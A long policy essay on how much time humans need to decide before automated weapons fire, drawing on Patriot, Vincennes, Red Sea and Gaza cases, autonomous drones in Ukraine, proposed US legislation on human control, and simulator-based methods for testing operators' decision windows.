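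A minute is several times as long as the 14 seconds in the munition example, and the crew could have used it to wait. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is coming at them, and the Army had trained Patriot crews, according to the Ministry of Defence, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

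They also had very little to check the system against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of transponder query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They might have reached the same answer even if they had thought for the whole minute, because they had only one working query and no second source.

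The most important decisions came before the engagement. The computer's programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. Planners had also written landing procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries could shoot.

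The American account is narrower. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the failed transponder led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but counted those rules among the causes.

### An order to get ready

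After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could physically launch until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, firing now required human approval, whereas before it had gone ahead unless someone vetoed it.

Some days later the radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

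The director had made an activation decision while believing it was only a preparation. Either the director didn't know which mode the batteries were in, or forgot it under pressure. The failure concerned two of the four parts of cognitive alignment: who does what, and what the machine would do next. Deliberating longer about the supposed missile would not have corrected either belief, since the director wasn't yet trying to decide whether to fire. Asking a battery's crew which mode it was in might have taken a few seconds.

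Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so the last useful decision comes after launch. An Army board thought there was enough evidence at the time to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He is probably right that aborting was much harder than it sounds. Hawley doesn't believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. To stop the interceptor, somebody had to realise during its flight that there was no ballistic missile, even though the system indicated that there was one.

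After this second loss, Patriot units lost the authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to engage.

The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the testers departed from the script. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

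### Later shootdowns

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected a counterattack. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that soldiers had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its display was wrong by about 105 degrees. The operator mistook the airliner, which was flying away from Tehran, for a target approaching the city. He could not reach his command centre and fired without the permission he needed. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

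On this account, the operator could have watched the display for much longer and still seen the aircraft going the wrong way. The unit's rules required him to hold fire if he heard nothing from the command centre, but he didn't follow them. Iran could have made an even safer decision earlier, by closing its airspace to airliners that night. A Canadian government team agreed that misidentification was the likely cause but found that Iran had published little evidence for the details, so the 105-degree figure rests mainly on Iran's word. The Cove's article blames the level of automation here too, although in Iran's own account the operator chose to fire.

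The US Navy's mistaken shootdown in December 2024 is much better documented. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea that had been mistaken for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the carrier strike group's staff got the first sign of trouble at 11:25. The group's lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

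For almost five minutes, about twenty times as long as the munition operator's 14 seconds, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. Such an order would have come too late for the jet that a missile had already hit, but five minutes is long enough for a ship to fire again. People knew that something was badly wrong and could talk to each other, yet nobody gave the order. A specification that counts only the operator's reaction time would leave out this kind of delay.

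Another friendly-fire shootdown took place over Kuwait in 2026, during the fighting with Iran. Nobody died. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published within days, compares it with older cases and quotes a retired service member who found it puzzling. Despite its title, the article offers no evidence that AI or a lack of time caused the mistake. Until investigators publish the timeline, the case shows little more than that such mistakes still happen.

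People also make mistakes of this kind without automated weapons. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon wounded two people on its own side. All the sources had agreed, but they were tired people on the same smoky ridge who expected the same enemy. This is one man's memory after seventeen years, though an officer has little reason to invent such a mistake. Ramos now argues that machines should help people make such decisions by pointing out contradictions, but should not make the decisions themselves.

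### Systems that recommend targets

Reports from current wars are at a much earlier stage than these investigations, and early accounts can be badly wrong even when they come from senior officials. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft the Vincennes had shot down was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this with Fogarty's report, which found that the aircraft had been climbing, inside the corridor, at between 400 and 475 miles per hour. Crowe had access to the ship's officers, while most reporters on Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have had less information.

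Many of their reports concern software that recommends targets to people, who then decide which to attack, usually with ordinary weapons. This software isn't an autonomous weapon, but people can rubber-stamp its suggestions too.

The best-known figure comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. They interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, and did this dozens of times a day. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

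The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal requirements. This conflicts with the reporting on what the software did, but less directly with the reported 20 seconds, because an army can require an independent examination that some of its officers skip, especially early in a war.

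Six insiders describe a similar practice, so their testimony is worth taking seriously. But they all spoke to one team of journalists, and the Guardian published the same testimony, so its article is not independent confirmation. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of how long he usually took, not a measurement. It is good evidence that at least some reviews were very short, but it doesn't reliably show the average for the whole army.

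If the figure is right, fast weapons do not explain why the reviews were so short. According to the report, the army often attacked these people at home, at night, and an officer deciding about someone in a house usually has no deadline 20 seconds away. Sixty such reviews take only 20 minutes, so even a busy officer could probably have spent longer on each. The reviews were short because of a demand for more targets, or because of trust in the list, and they left the officer checking a fact that gave almost no indication of whether the machine was right. Slowing the software down would not have changed that. The officer would have needed other evidence about the person and a reason to look at it.

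In Ukraine, the defence ministry's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment. The Cipher Brief reports that it can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, while people still validate the targets and decide which to attack. At that rate, one analyst on duty at all times would have 50 seconds to review each asset, and thirty sharing the work would have 25 minutes. To tell whether review has become a formality, we would also need to know how many analysts there are and what share of the assets anyone considers attacking. The article, an opinion piece, asks whether it has, and states that rubber-stamping has already been observed in Gaza.

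There is even less evidence on decision times from the 2026 war with Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing press reports and a podcast, describes US forces using the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude built in. The group writes that this let them strike more targets, and faster, than people could have alone. It also mentions documented targeting errors and a letter in which US senators asked the defence secretary about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties.

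The group doesn't establish that the software caused any of those errors. An analyst may have supplied an old address, or a weapon may have missed. The group says it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the system's recommendations and step in. It doesn't give a review time for even one strike. Its paper argues for a law that sets a minimum decision window, so it had good reason to cite a review time if one were public. For now, the Iran war is evidence that AI has sped up the production of targets, but we don't know how long anyone looked at them.

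### Weapons that finish or choose an attack alone

Many attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that often fails near the target, where jammers are strongest and a low-flying drone loses its line of sight. Manufacturers have therefore added software that follows a target after the operator selects it on the screen. A drone with this software is closer to a guided missile than to a weapon that chooses its own targets, but the decision deadline moves earlier, to the moment when the link fails.

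If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 600 metres from a truck, no one can call off the attack for the last 30 seconds. An operator who had the truck clearly in view and knew who was near it loses little, but one who selected a blurred shape, expecting to see it better on the way in, loses the part of the flight when a mistake would have become obvious. The software may also switch to a different vehicle without anyone knowing if something blocks its view.

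Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval would lead to more deaths than it prevented. This is plausible because most things flying towards a Ukrainian city in a drone raid are Russian drones, and a miss can kill people in their homes. Navies apply the same reasoning to missiles. The Patriot cases suggest that the argument is weaker when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

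In 2026 journalists also reported strikes in which the weapon chose its own target among people or objects on the ground. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two of them. In one, in 2024, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets in an area people had selected. One of the source articles calls the attack a one-time test.

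The main named witness sells drones and could benefit from a reputation for building weapons that work without a pilot, so the attack itself is more credible than the details of what the software did. If the account is accurate, nobody had a decision to make after launch. To avoid a mistake, the people responsible relied on their belief that only enemy soldiers were in the field.

The other case is from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. People had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people who were sheltering.

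Wreckage is good evidence that a drone had no radio link, since analysts can examine the parts, but weaker evidence of what the software recognised in its last seconds. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones fly without a link behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards. In this case the drone hit a building on its way to something else, and may never have mistaken the people for a target. The operators had chosen a type of object to destroy, but no one could react to what lay between the drone and the tanks. An operator with a link might have steered around the building.

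Castellanos-Jankiewicz relies on other people's reporting of both cases and uses them to argue for a treaty. The accounts still establish what the investigations can't, that the decision window after launch can be zero seconds by design, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. In every shootdown above, somebody could at least have held fire or called off the attack before the end.

### Decisions that leave no report

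Nobody convenes a board of inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire. If Rogers had waited a little longer and seen the aircraft pass over the Vincennes, there would have been no investigation. He had already held fire once. He had told headquarters he would shoot at 20 miles, then waited about another minute and a half, partly because the ship had picked up no radar signals from an F-14.

The investigation contains a rare count of such non-events. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, and none ended with the destruction of an airliner. Crews evidently decided repeatedly not to fire, in similar conditions and with similar equipment. But the count doesn't include how long they took, how close the aircraft came or what changed their minds, which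 a designer would need to know.

The Patriot figures have the same gap. Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a mistake rate of 18% per engagement. That isn't the rate at which crews misjudged what they saw, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that a battery tracked and left alone. Coalition pilots flew thousands of missions over Iraq in those weeks, so the rate per aircraft must have been tiny. Some pilots still avoided areas near the batteries.

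Investigators can also make a decision look easier than it was. Fogarty's team worked from tapes that gave the airliner's altitude to the foot, while Rogers had people shouting over a crowded circuit in a ship turning hard enough to throw books off the desks. The tapes also leave some doubt about the timing. Fogarty counts 7 minutes and 8 seconds from detection to the missiles' impact, while Crist counts 7 minutes and 5 seconds from detection to the decision to fire. The two counts conflict, since more than half a minute passed between the decision and the impact.

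Memory is even less reliable. Several of the crew were sure that the airliner had been at about 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. The tapes show that the aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. He had probably seen the number on his screen then and later remembered it as coming before the launch. Without the tapes, investigators would have had four or five sincere witnesses to a descent before the launch that never happened. The best reports from Gaza rely on roughly the same number of people.

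## Whether a decision before activation can replace one during the attack

Once a drone without a radio link takes off, as in the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia strikes, nobody can correct it. People must decide beforehand which weapon to use, what it may attack, where and for how long. Some military writers and philosophers think such a decision can be enough, and that rules should focus on it. Their argument is good when the machine must act faster than people can, as on the ship with the negative decision window.

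### Control by setting limits

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) goes further and argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. On this view, whether a human is in the loop depends on how much of the process the loop includes.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes a similar case from simpler devices. Once somebody sets a thermostat, it keeps the room at that temperature without further input. A grenade can't tell soldiers from civilians, so a soldier has to judge who might be inside a building before throwing one in. Wood also imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its commander can keep it away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely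 to be out driving. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct human control of every attack would outlaw anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

These examples show that people can shape an attack they don't watch, but not that designing and launching a weapon always amounts to control. People also designed, chose and placed every landmine, and Deveraux cites mines as a precedent for trusting decisions made in advance. But most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians long after the reason for laying them has gone. Deveraux's idea of a minefield made of circling drones is better in this respect, because the commander could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass. However, that decision would come after activation and would need a working communications link.

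### Four pillars and one mission

Deveraux is more convincing about a gap in US policy. Directive 3000.09 covers in detail how to get a weapon approved for development but contains little about what a commander must do before using one. Deveraux proposes four "pillars" to fill this gap.

The first is certification. The people who plan and run these missions would need special training and a formal qualification, and one Army organisation would be responsible for doctrine. The second is authority to release the weapon. If certified staff have planned a lawful attack, that would count as enough human judgement to launch. A division might approve the launch of weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion might approve the launch of less controversial ones.

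The third pillar, restrictions, would include limits on the types of target and a checklist for each operation covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The last item matters most for timing, but Deveraux doesn't suggest a figure or a way to calculate one. Under the fourth pillar, accountability, units would report and investigate mistakes, and the Pentagon might keep a database of them like the one it keeps for aviation accidents.

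One of Deveraux's imagined missions is a coordinated attack on command posts and long-range rocket launchers. The headquarters can watch only some of the places where these might be, so it sends autonomous munitions to search the rest, including areas where radio links may fail. Planners program the munitions to look for tents that give off strong electromagnetic signals, or for the distinctive features of a rocket pod. The planners limit the search to suspected enemy areas and tie it to the wider attack's timetable. A munition that finds nothing returns or destroys itself.

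The limits on place and time would probably prevent many mistakes, but a field hospital is also a group of tents and may have radios and generators. Deveraux expects many of the strikes to go unobserved, which weakens the fourth pillar, because nobody can investigate an unnoticed mistake. Follow-up reconnaissance, which the monograph suggests for a similar mission, would catch only some of these mistakes.

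### Writing the decision down

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes more fully how a commander might make a good decision in advance. It adapts the advance care directive from medicine, which records the treatments a patient would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what a commander authorises a machine to do when events move too fast for people, or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention.

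Devitt lists nine kinds of content, including a description of the weapon, the conditions it needs, the authorised missions and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records to keep for later review. Devitt does not list an expiry time separately, although the mission limits could include one.

Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission with lawyers and technical experts in a simulator that changes the speed of events. A missile attack that lasts 20 seconds could be stretched to several minutes so officers can think through each choice. Four hours of searching could be cut to the few moments when something happened. The commander would do much of the thinking before the decision window opens. Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent, so a commander who signed after getting partial or misleading information would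 not bear full moral responsibility for the decision.

Advance care directives are the medical precedent, and Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss in advance everything that might happen. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a small set of acceptable actions.

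This helps with the weapon but not with its surroundings, because refugees and enemy soldiers have not agreed to the plan. In a hospital, doctors and relatives can also notice that a directive doesn't fit the situation, but nobody can do this for a munition without a communication link. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, while most of the risks a commander accepts fall on strangers.

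### How fast a decision ages

An archer can wait for the wind to drop but can't correct for a gust after releasing the arrow. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses archery to explain that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to have its effect and what might change in the meantime.

A simple model shows how much the surroundings matter. Suppose that events which would make the commander reconsider happen at random, λ times an hour on average. The chance that at least one has happened *t* hours after the decision is

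1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If the commander will accept only a small risk *r* that the decision is out of date, the longest safe interval between decision and effect is roughly

*t* = *r* ÷ λ

If the scene changes twice as fast, the decision stays good for half as long.

In an invented example, a ship defends itself against missiles over empty sea, and a drone hunts military vehicles for four hours near a town. On average, an unexpected aircraft enters the ship's area once every 50 hours, and something relevant, such as a bus stopping beside an army truck, happens near the town every 2 hours. At an accepted risk of 1%, a decision made before activation stays valid for 30 minutes for the ship and just over one minute for the drone.

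The next table gives the chance that something relevant has changed between a person's last look at the scene and a strike. It covers the case where a person looks at regular intervals, renewing or withdrawing permission each time, and a strike is equally likely at any moment in between.

| Time between human decisions | Ship over empty sea | Drone near a town |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4% | 57% |
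| 1 hour | 1% | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 2% |

If the commander decides only once, at launch, more than half of the drone's strikes would depend on a judgement that the commander might no longer make. The figures are not rates of mistaken engagements, because the bus may have driven off again before the strike.

The US armed forces faced this problem in the 1990s, when they developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which searched an area for vehicles by itself. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, it passed its tests but never entered service. Leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. Deveraux believes that AI and cheap drones have since made such weapons worthwhile. Better recognition would reduce misidentification,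 but a munition that correctly identifies a tank can still kill the driver of the tow truck next to it.

### The ship and the drone

For the ship, a decision before activation can replace one during the attack. Boulanin and colleagues accept that people can't exercise careful judgement at machine speed when many missiles are attacking a ship, and they want tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to compensate. Such limits are practical at sea. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. Officers can also restrict automatic fire to objects faster than the 1,035 knots calculated earlier, which no airliner in service can reach. They are still on board and can turn off the automatic mode when the threat has passed. The main danger is using that mode where other ships or aircraft are present, as the Army did with Patriot in Iraq.

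Limits set in advance are much less effective near a town. For attacks on an enemy supply route, Deveraux suggests letting munitions strike when they detect three or more vehicles together or identify a fuel transporter. Near a town, the vehicles could be an aid convoy, and the fuel transporter could be supplying a petrol station. Deveraux expects the first such weapons to stay far from civilians, and so might well not send the drone there. A road near a town is neither static nor predictable, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

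They also treat an attack as starting when somebody activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. The duty in Article 57 to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong would then last for the drone's whole four hours, but without a link nobody could act on it. Others hold that an attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. On that reading, the attack begins when no person is there to judge it. Either way, sending this drone without a link is hard to justify if one with a link is available.

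In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) ask what causes a shortage of time for decisions. They write mainly about software that advises people, but the question applies equally to weapons. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Even there, faster detection by AI may not give leaders more time to think, since they may need the minutes it saves to check whether the AI is right.

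In Gaza, by contrast, the shortage of time was artificial, if the press reports are accurate. One source said automation had raised target output from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors expected reviewers to keep up. Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process where people make high-stakes judgements.

The ship is inherently short of time, but the drone's shortage is mostly induced, because the drone can usually circle while someone looks at the picture.

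### Expiry times and forced returns

An expiry time makes the weapon stop attacking when its commander's decision has become too old to trust. The weapon needs only a clock to apply it, so it works even when the enemy jams the communications link. The expiry time should depend on when the surroundings are likely to change rather than on how long the battery lasts. If Wood's anti-tank weapon is searching farmland at night, its permission to attack should expire before the farmers start work, even if it could fly for another three hours.

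A forced return to the operator does more, because it brings in new information. At a set time the weapon must request permission to continue, and it stops if no answer comes. In the table, renewing the drone's permission every 20 minutes lowers the chance of an out-of-date judgement from 57% to 8%, but the commander and operator must then make 12 decisions in four hours instead of one. Renewing it every 5 minutes requires 48. At that rate, an operator with 20 drones would get a request every 15 seconds on average, and would probably start approving them without looking properly. Renewal is also worthless if the operator has no fresh picture of the scene, because it extends the permission without updating the judgement.

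For a drone that can circle, it makes more sense to have the operator decide each time it finds a target. The operator can then examine the vehicle about to be attacked, rather than an empty road. In the earlier example, the operator had 277 seconds to do this. An expiry time is still useful as a backup if the link fails.

An enemy can block a forced return by jamming the link, just as it can block approval. Deveraux points out that the US directive's limits on time and area already create this problem for units with poor communications. An expiry time set before launch reduces the problem by allowing some attacks without a link, though under the model these could continue for only about a minute near a town.

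### Whether the law should require approval

In July 2026, members of both parties in the U.S. Congress introduced H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, but would exempt missile defence. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

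Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, fear that officials would turn these words into a rigid requirement for real-time approval. They argue in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* that this could increase civilian and American deaths and weaken deterrence. In their example, a commander authorises a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. If another approval were required in the last seconds, an operator who has been awake for 18 hours might simply click, with no time to check anything.

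They also compare tank gunners with experimental algorithms. The Army could consider gunners ready for battle once they identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while the algorithms were right about 98.8% of the time. But these figures come from recognition tasks, which may not have been equally difficult. Neither measures how well a person or a machine would judge whether a correctly identified vehicle is still a lawful target with a bus beside it.

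The sponsors' case starts from the moral principle that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). There is also a practical worry that, if an early decision always counts as human control, a commander could sign one broad order in the morning and use it to justify whatever the weapons do that day.

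Supporters can answer the charge of rigidity by pointing to the bill's three alternatives and its exemption, under which the ship could still defend itself. Wesley and Poynton concede that the wording leaves room for judgement at different points. To avoid a blank cheque, they would require limits on area and time, thresholds for aborting, a record of every action and a legally accountable commander. They would also require commanders to remain able to supervise and stop the operation, which is sensible but impossible for a munition without a link. Their proposal therefore relies on late decisions more than one would expect from their argument.

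The two sides are closer on the test cases than the dispute implies. Wesley and Poynton want the strongest requirements for direct human review in populated areas, which would cover the drone near the town. The two sides disagree mainly about intermediate cases, such as armoured vehicles in open country with few civilians and a link that often fails.

Other proposals fit the two fears better. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Depending on how the Pentagon applied the act, the commander could have to approve every attack. Tom Barrett, a sponsor of H.R. 9729, proposed a looser rule. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require only "appropriate levels of human judgment"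 for offensive lethal force and would let the defence secretary waive that requirement in some cases.

H.R. 9729 could turn out loose or strict. If a planning meeting counts as "oversight", a commander could comply without anyone watching the attack. But for its first five years, the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source other than AI. When a drone finds its own targets, there is no particular vehicle to verify before take-off, so somebody would have to verify the target during the flight, unless the Pentagon decided that checking the search area beforehand was enough.

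## Setting a decision window and testing it before fielding

A law that requires human approval can still leave a person only one second to give it. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress also require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force.

Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives examples such as the Trophy system, which takes milliseconds to destroy a rocket fired at a tank, and weapons that shoot down artillery shells. The five-second minimum would apply by default to less urgent decisions to attack people, vehicles, ships or aircraft.

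ARI counts the five seconds from the machine's recommendation to the engagement. If "engagement" means impact, a weapon could comply with the law and still leave its operator no time to decide. With the delays in the tractor example, if the munition hit the vehicle five seconds after the match, the operator's deadline would come one second after the match, before the operator had seen anything. To prevent this, the law would have to count only the time the operator has to decide.

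### Where the five seconds come from

ARI takes its lower limit from the driving study by Lu and colleagues. According to the group's summary, people need at least about 3 seconds to build minimal situation awareness and gain little after about 7. But those are the times at which participants stopped clearly improving at placing cars in lanes and counting them. Participants took longer to judge positions and speeds, and no clip was exactly five seconds long.

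For an upper limit, ARI cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds made identification worse, and infers that waiting longer than this can be harmful. But the ten seconds in that research were not time for waiting or thinking. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had volunteers play a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends, telling them apart by their uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. The volunteers could also call up a map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot.

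In a first experiment, volunteers with this map shot at fewer friends than volunteers without any aid. In a second, the dots in some rounds showed where the friends had been ten seconds earlier. In those rounds, the volunteers shot at more friends and about the same share of enemies. Telling them about the delay did not improve their performance.

Bryant and Smith call their choice of a ten-second delay "somewhat arbitrary", and they tested no other. They did not analyse response times because they couldn't tell when a volunteer had noticed a figure. Their experiment therefore gives no upper limit on time to think.

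Delay does matter for the munition's display. A lorry moving at 10 m/s is 20 metres ahead of its image with a 2-second delay and 100 metres ahead with a 10-second delay. A warning on the screen may not be enough, since it didn't help the volunteers. A specification should therefore limit the age of the picture as well as the length of the decision window.

ARI's third piece of evidence is the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Citing Hawley, ARI says the crew had less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute, twelve times ARI's proposed minimum. ARI also argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less, which would make its proposed minimum of five seconds too short.

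The minimum might not have applied to that crew anyway. ARI would exempt weapons that intercept incoming missiles, and the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as one. The same exemption would have covered the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down days later while engaging a false missile track, and the one that USS Gettysburg mistook for an anti-ship missile. An exemption for certain targets works only if they are identified correctly, and all three aircraft were misidentified.

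A forced delay could still have helped in one of these cases. If the Patriot screens had shown a five-second countdown, the battalion might have realised that its order to get ready was about to launch a missile.

### A floor and its price

ARI calls time "necessary but insufficient," and in addition to the five-second window it asks for training and for displays that show the basis of a recommendation. Commanders could require longer windows, for instance where there are many civilians. The proposal would also put the burden of justification on anyone who wanted a weapon to attack without a human decision, because they would need a waiver or an exemption.

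This is a good reason to have a minimum, regardless of what the driving studies show. But three or eight seconds would shift the burden just as well, so the five-second figure should not be taken as an estimate of how long people need. The officer in ARI's opening scene has time to read that the software is 94% confident about an attack boat, but not to ask whether the radio signal it detected comes from the boat in the picture. She probably couldn't find that out in five seconds either.

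The main objection is that an enemy without such a rule would shoot first. ARI concedes that the minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. The size of the disadvantage depends on the target. In five seconds a lorry at 10 m/s travels 50 metres, an attack boat at 40 knots about 100 metres, and a jet at 300 m/s 1.5 kilometres. The delay would seldom affect the outcome of an attack on the lorry or the boat, but it could determine who wins a fight between aircraft.

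ARI answers that American weapons already work despite delays in their data links, and that Aegis and Patriot already leave supervisors a few seconds. The point about data links is weak, because the five seconds would come on top of those delays. The comparison with Aegis and Patriot is also awkward, because ARI puts their supervisory windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than the proposed law would require.

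### Scoring decisions against the situation

Whether or not Congress sets a minimum, a weapons project has to find out how long its operators need. Ling Rothrock, an engineer at Pennsylvania State University, developed a suitable method. Rothrock's *Performance Measurement and Evaluation in Human-in-the-Loop Simulations* (2011) uses the "time window" as its basic unit, which relates the limits on what an operator may do to the time available to do it.

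Bolton, Campbell and colleagues (2004), in *TASP*, built the method into a simulator of a warship's air-defence team. The team leader identifies aircraft, a second person handles sensor data and sends warnings, and a third directs friendly fighters. One rule is to warn a hostile aircraft when it is between 50 and 40 nautical miles away. The software scores each warning on its timing.

| When the operator sends the warning | Score |
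|---|---|
| Beyond 50 miles, and the aircraft later comes closer | Early |
| Beyond 50 miles, and the aircraft never comes closer | False alarm |
| Between 50 and 40 miles | On time |
| Inside 40 miles | Late |
| Never | Missed |

Where possible, the software records whether an action was correct separately from whether it was on time, so an operator who labels an airliner as a fighter within the window counts as on time but wrong.

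The rule and the aircraft's movement set the decision window, regardless of what people can manage. An aircraft at 480 knots crosses those 10 miles in 75 seconds, while a missile at 1,000 m/s crosses them in about 19. A reaction time of 30 seconds is short enough for the aircraft but too long for the missile, so a test that reported only reaction times would not show whether operators could decide in time.

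The method also covers teams. If the leader misidentifies an aircraft, new windows open in which the other two members can correct the mistake. On the Vincennes, a record of these windows would have shown how long the officers had to contradict the report of a dive, and that none of them did. *Time windows-based team performance measures* compares teams using a "relative accuracy index", but for a weapon, testers should also report each kind of mistake separately, because a late veto kills someone and an unnecessary one usually doesn't.

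The simulator would need changes before anyone used it to test a munition. Bolton and colleagues simplified the work so that college students could learn it, and the aircraft data update only every six seconds. A six-second interval hardly matters in a 75-second window but is far too slow for a 14-second one.

For a munition that attacks unless vetoed, the scores would look like this:

| What the operator does | Munition has selected a tractor | Munition has selected a tank |
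|---|---|---|
| Vetoes in time | Correct | Wrong, and the tank escapes |
| Vetoes too late | Late, and the tractor is hit | Wrong, but without effect |
| Does nothing | Missed, and the tractor is hit | Correct |

A veto made before the picture arrives is early and can only be a guess. In the bottom right cell, an operator who has fallen asleep gets the same score as one who studied the tank and agreed. Testers can tell the two apart by asking the operator afterwards what the vehicle was and what was near it.

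### What the test should include

The people in the test should be the soldiers who will use the weapon, with the training they will actually get, because the engineers who built it know too well how it behaves. The soldiers should also wait a while before they have to make a decision. If a vehicle appears every minute, they stay more alert than anyone does in the second hour of watching an empty road.

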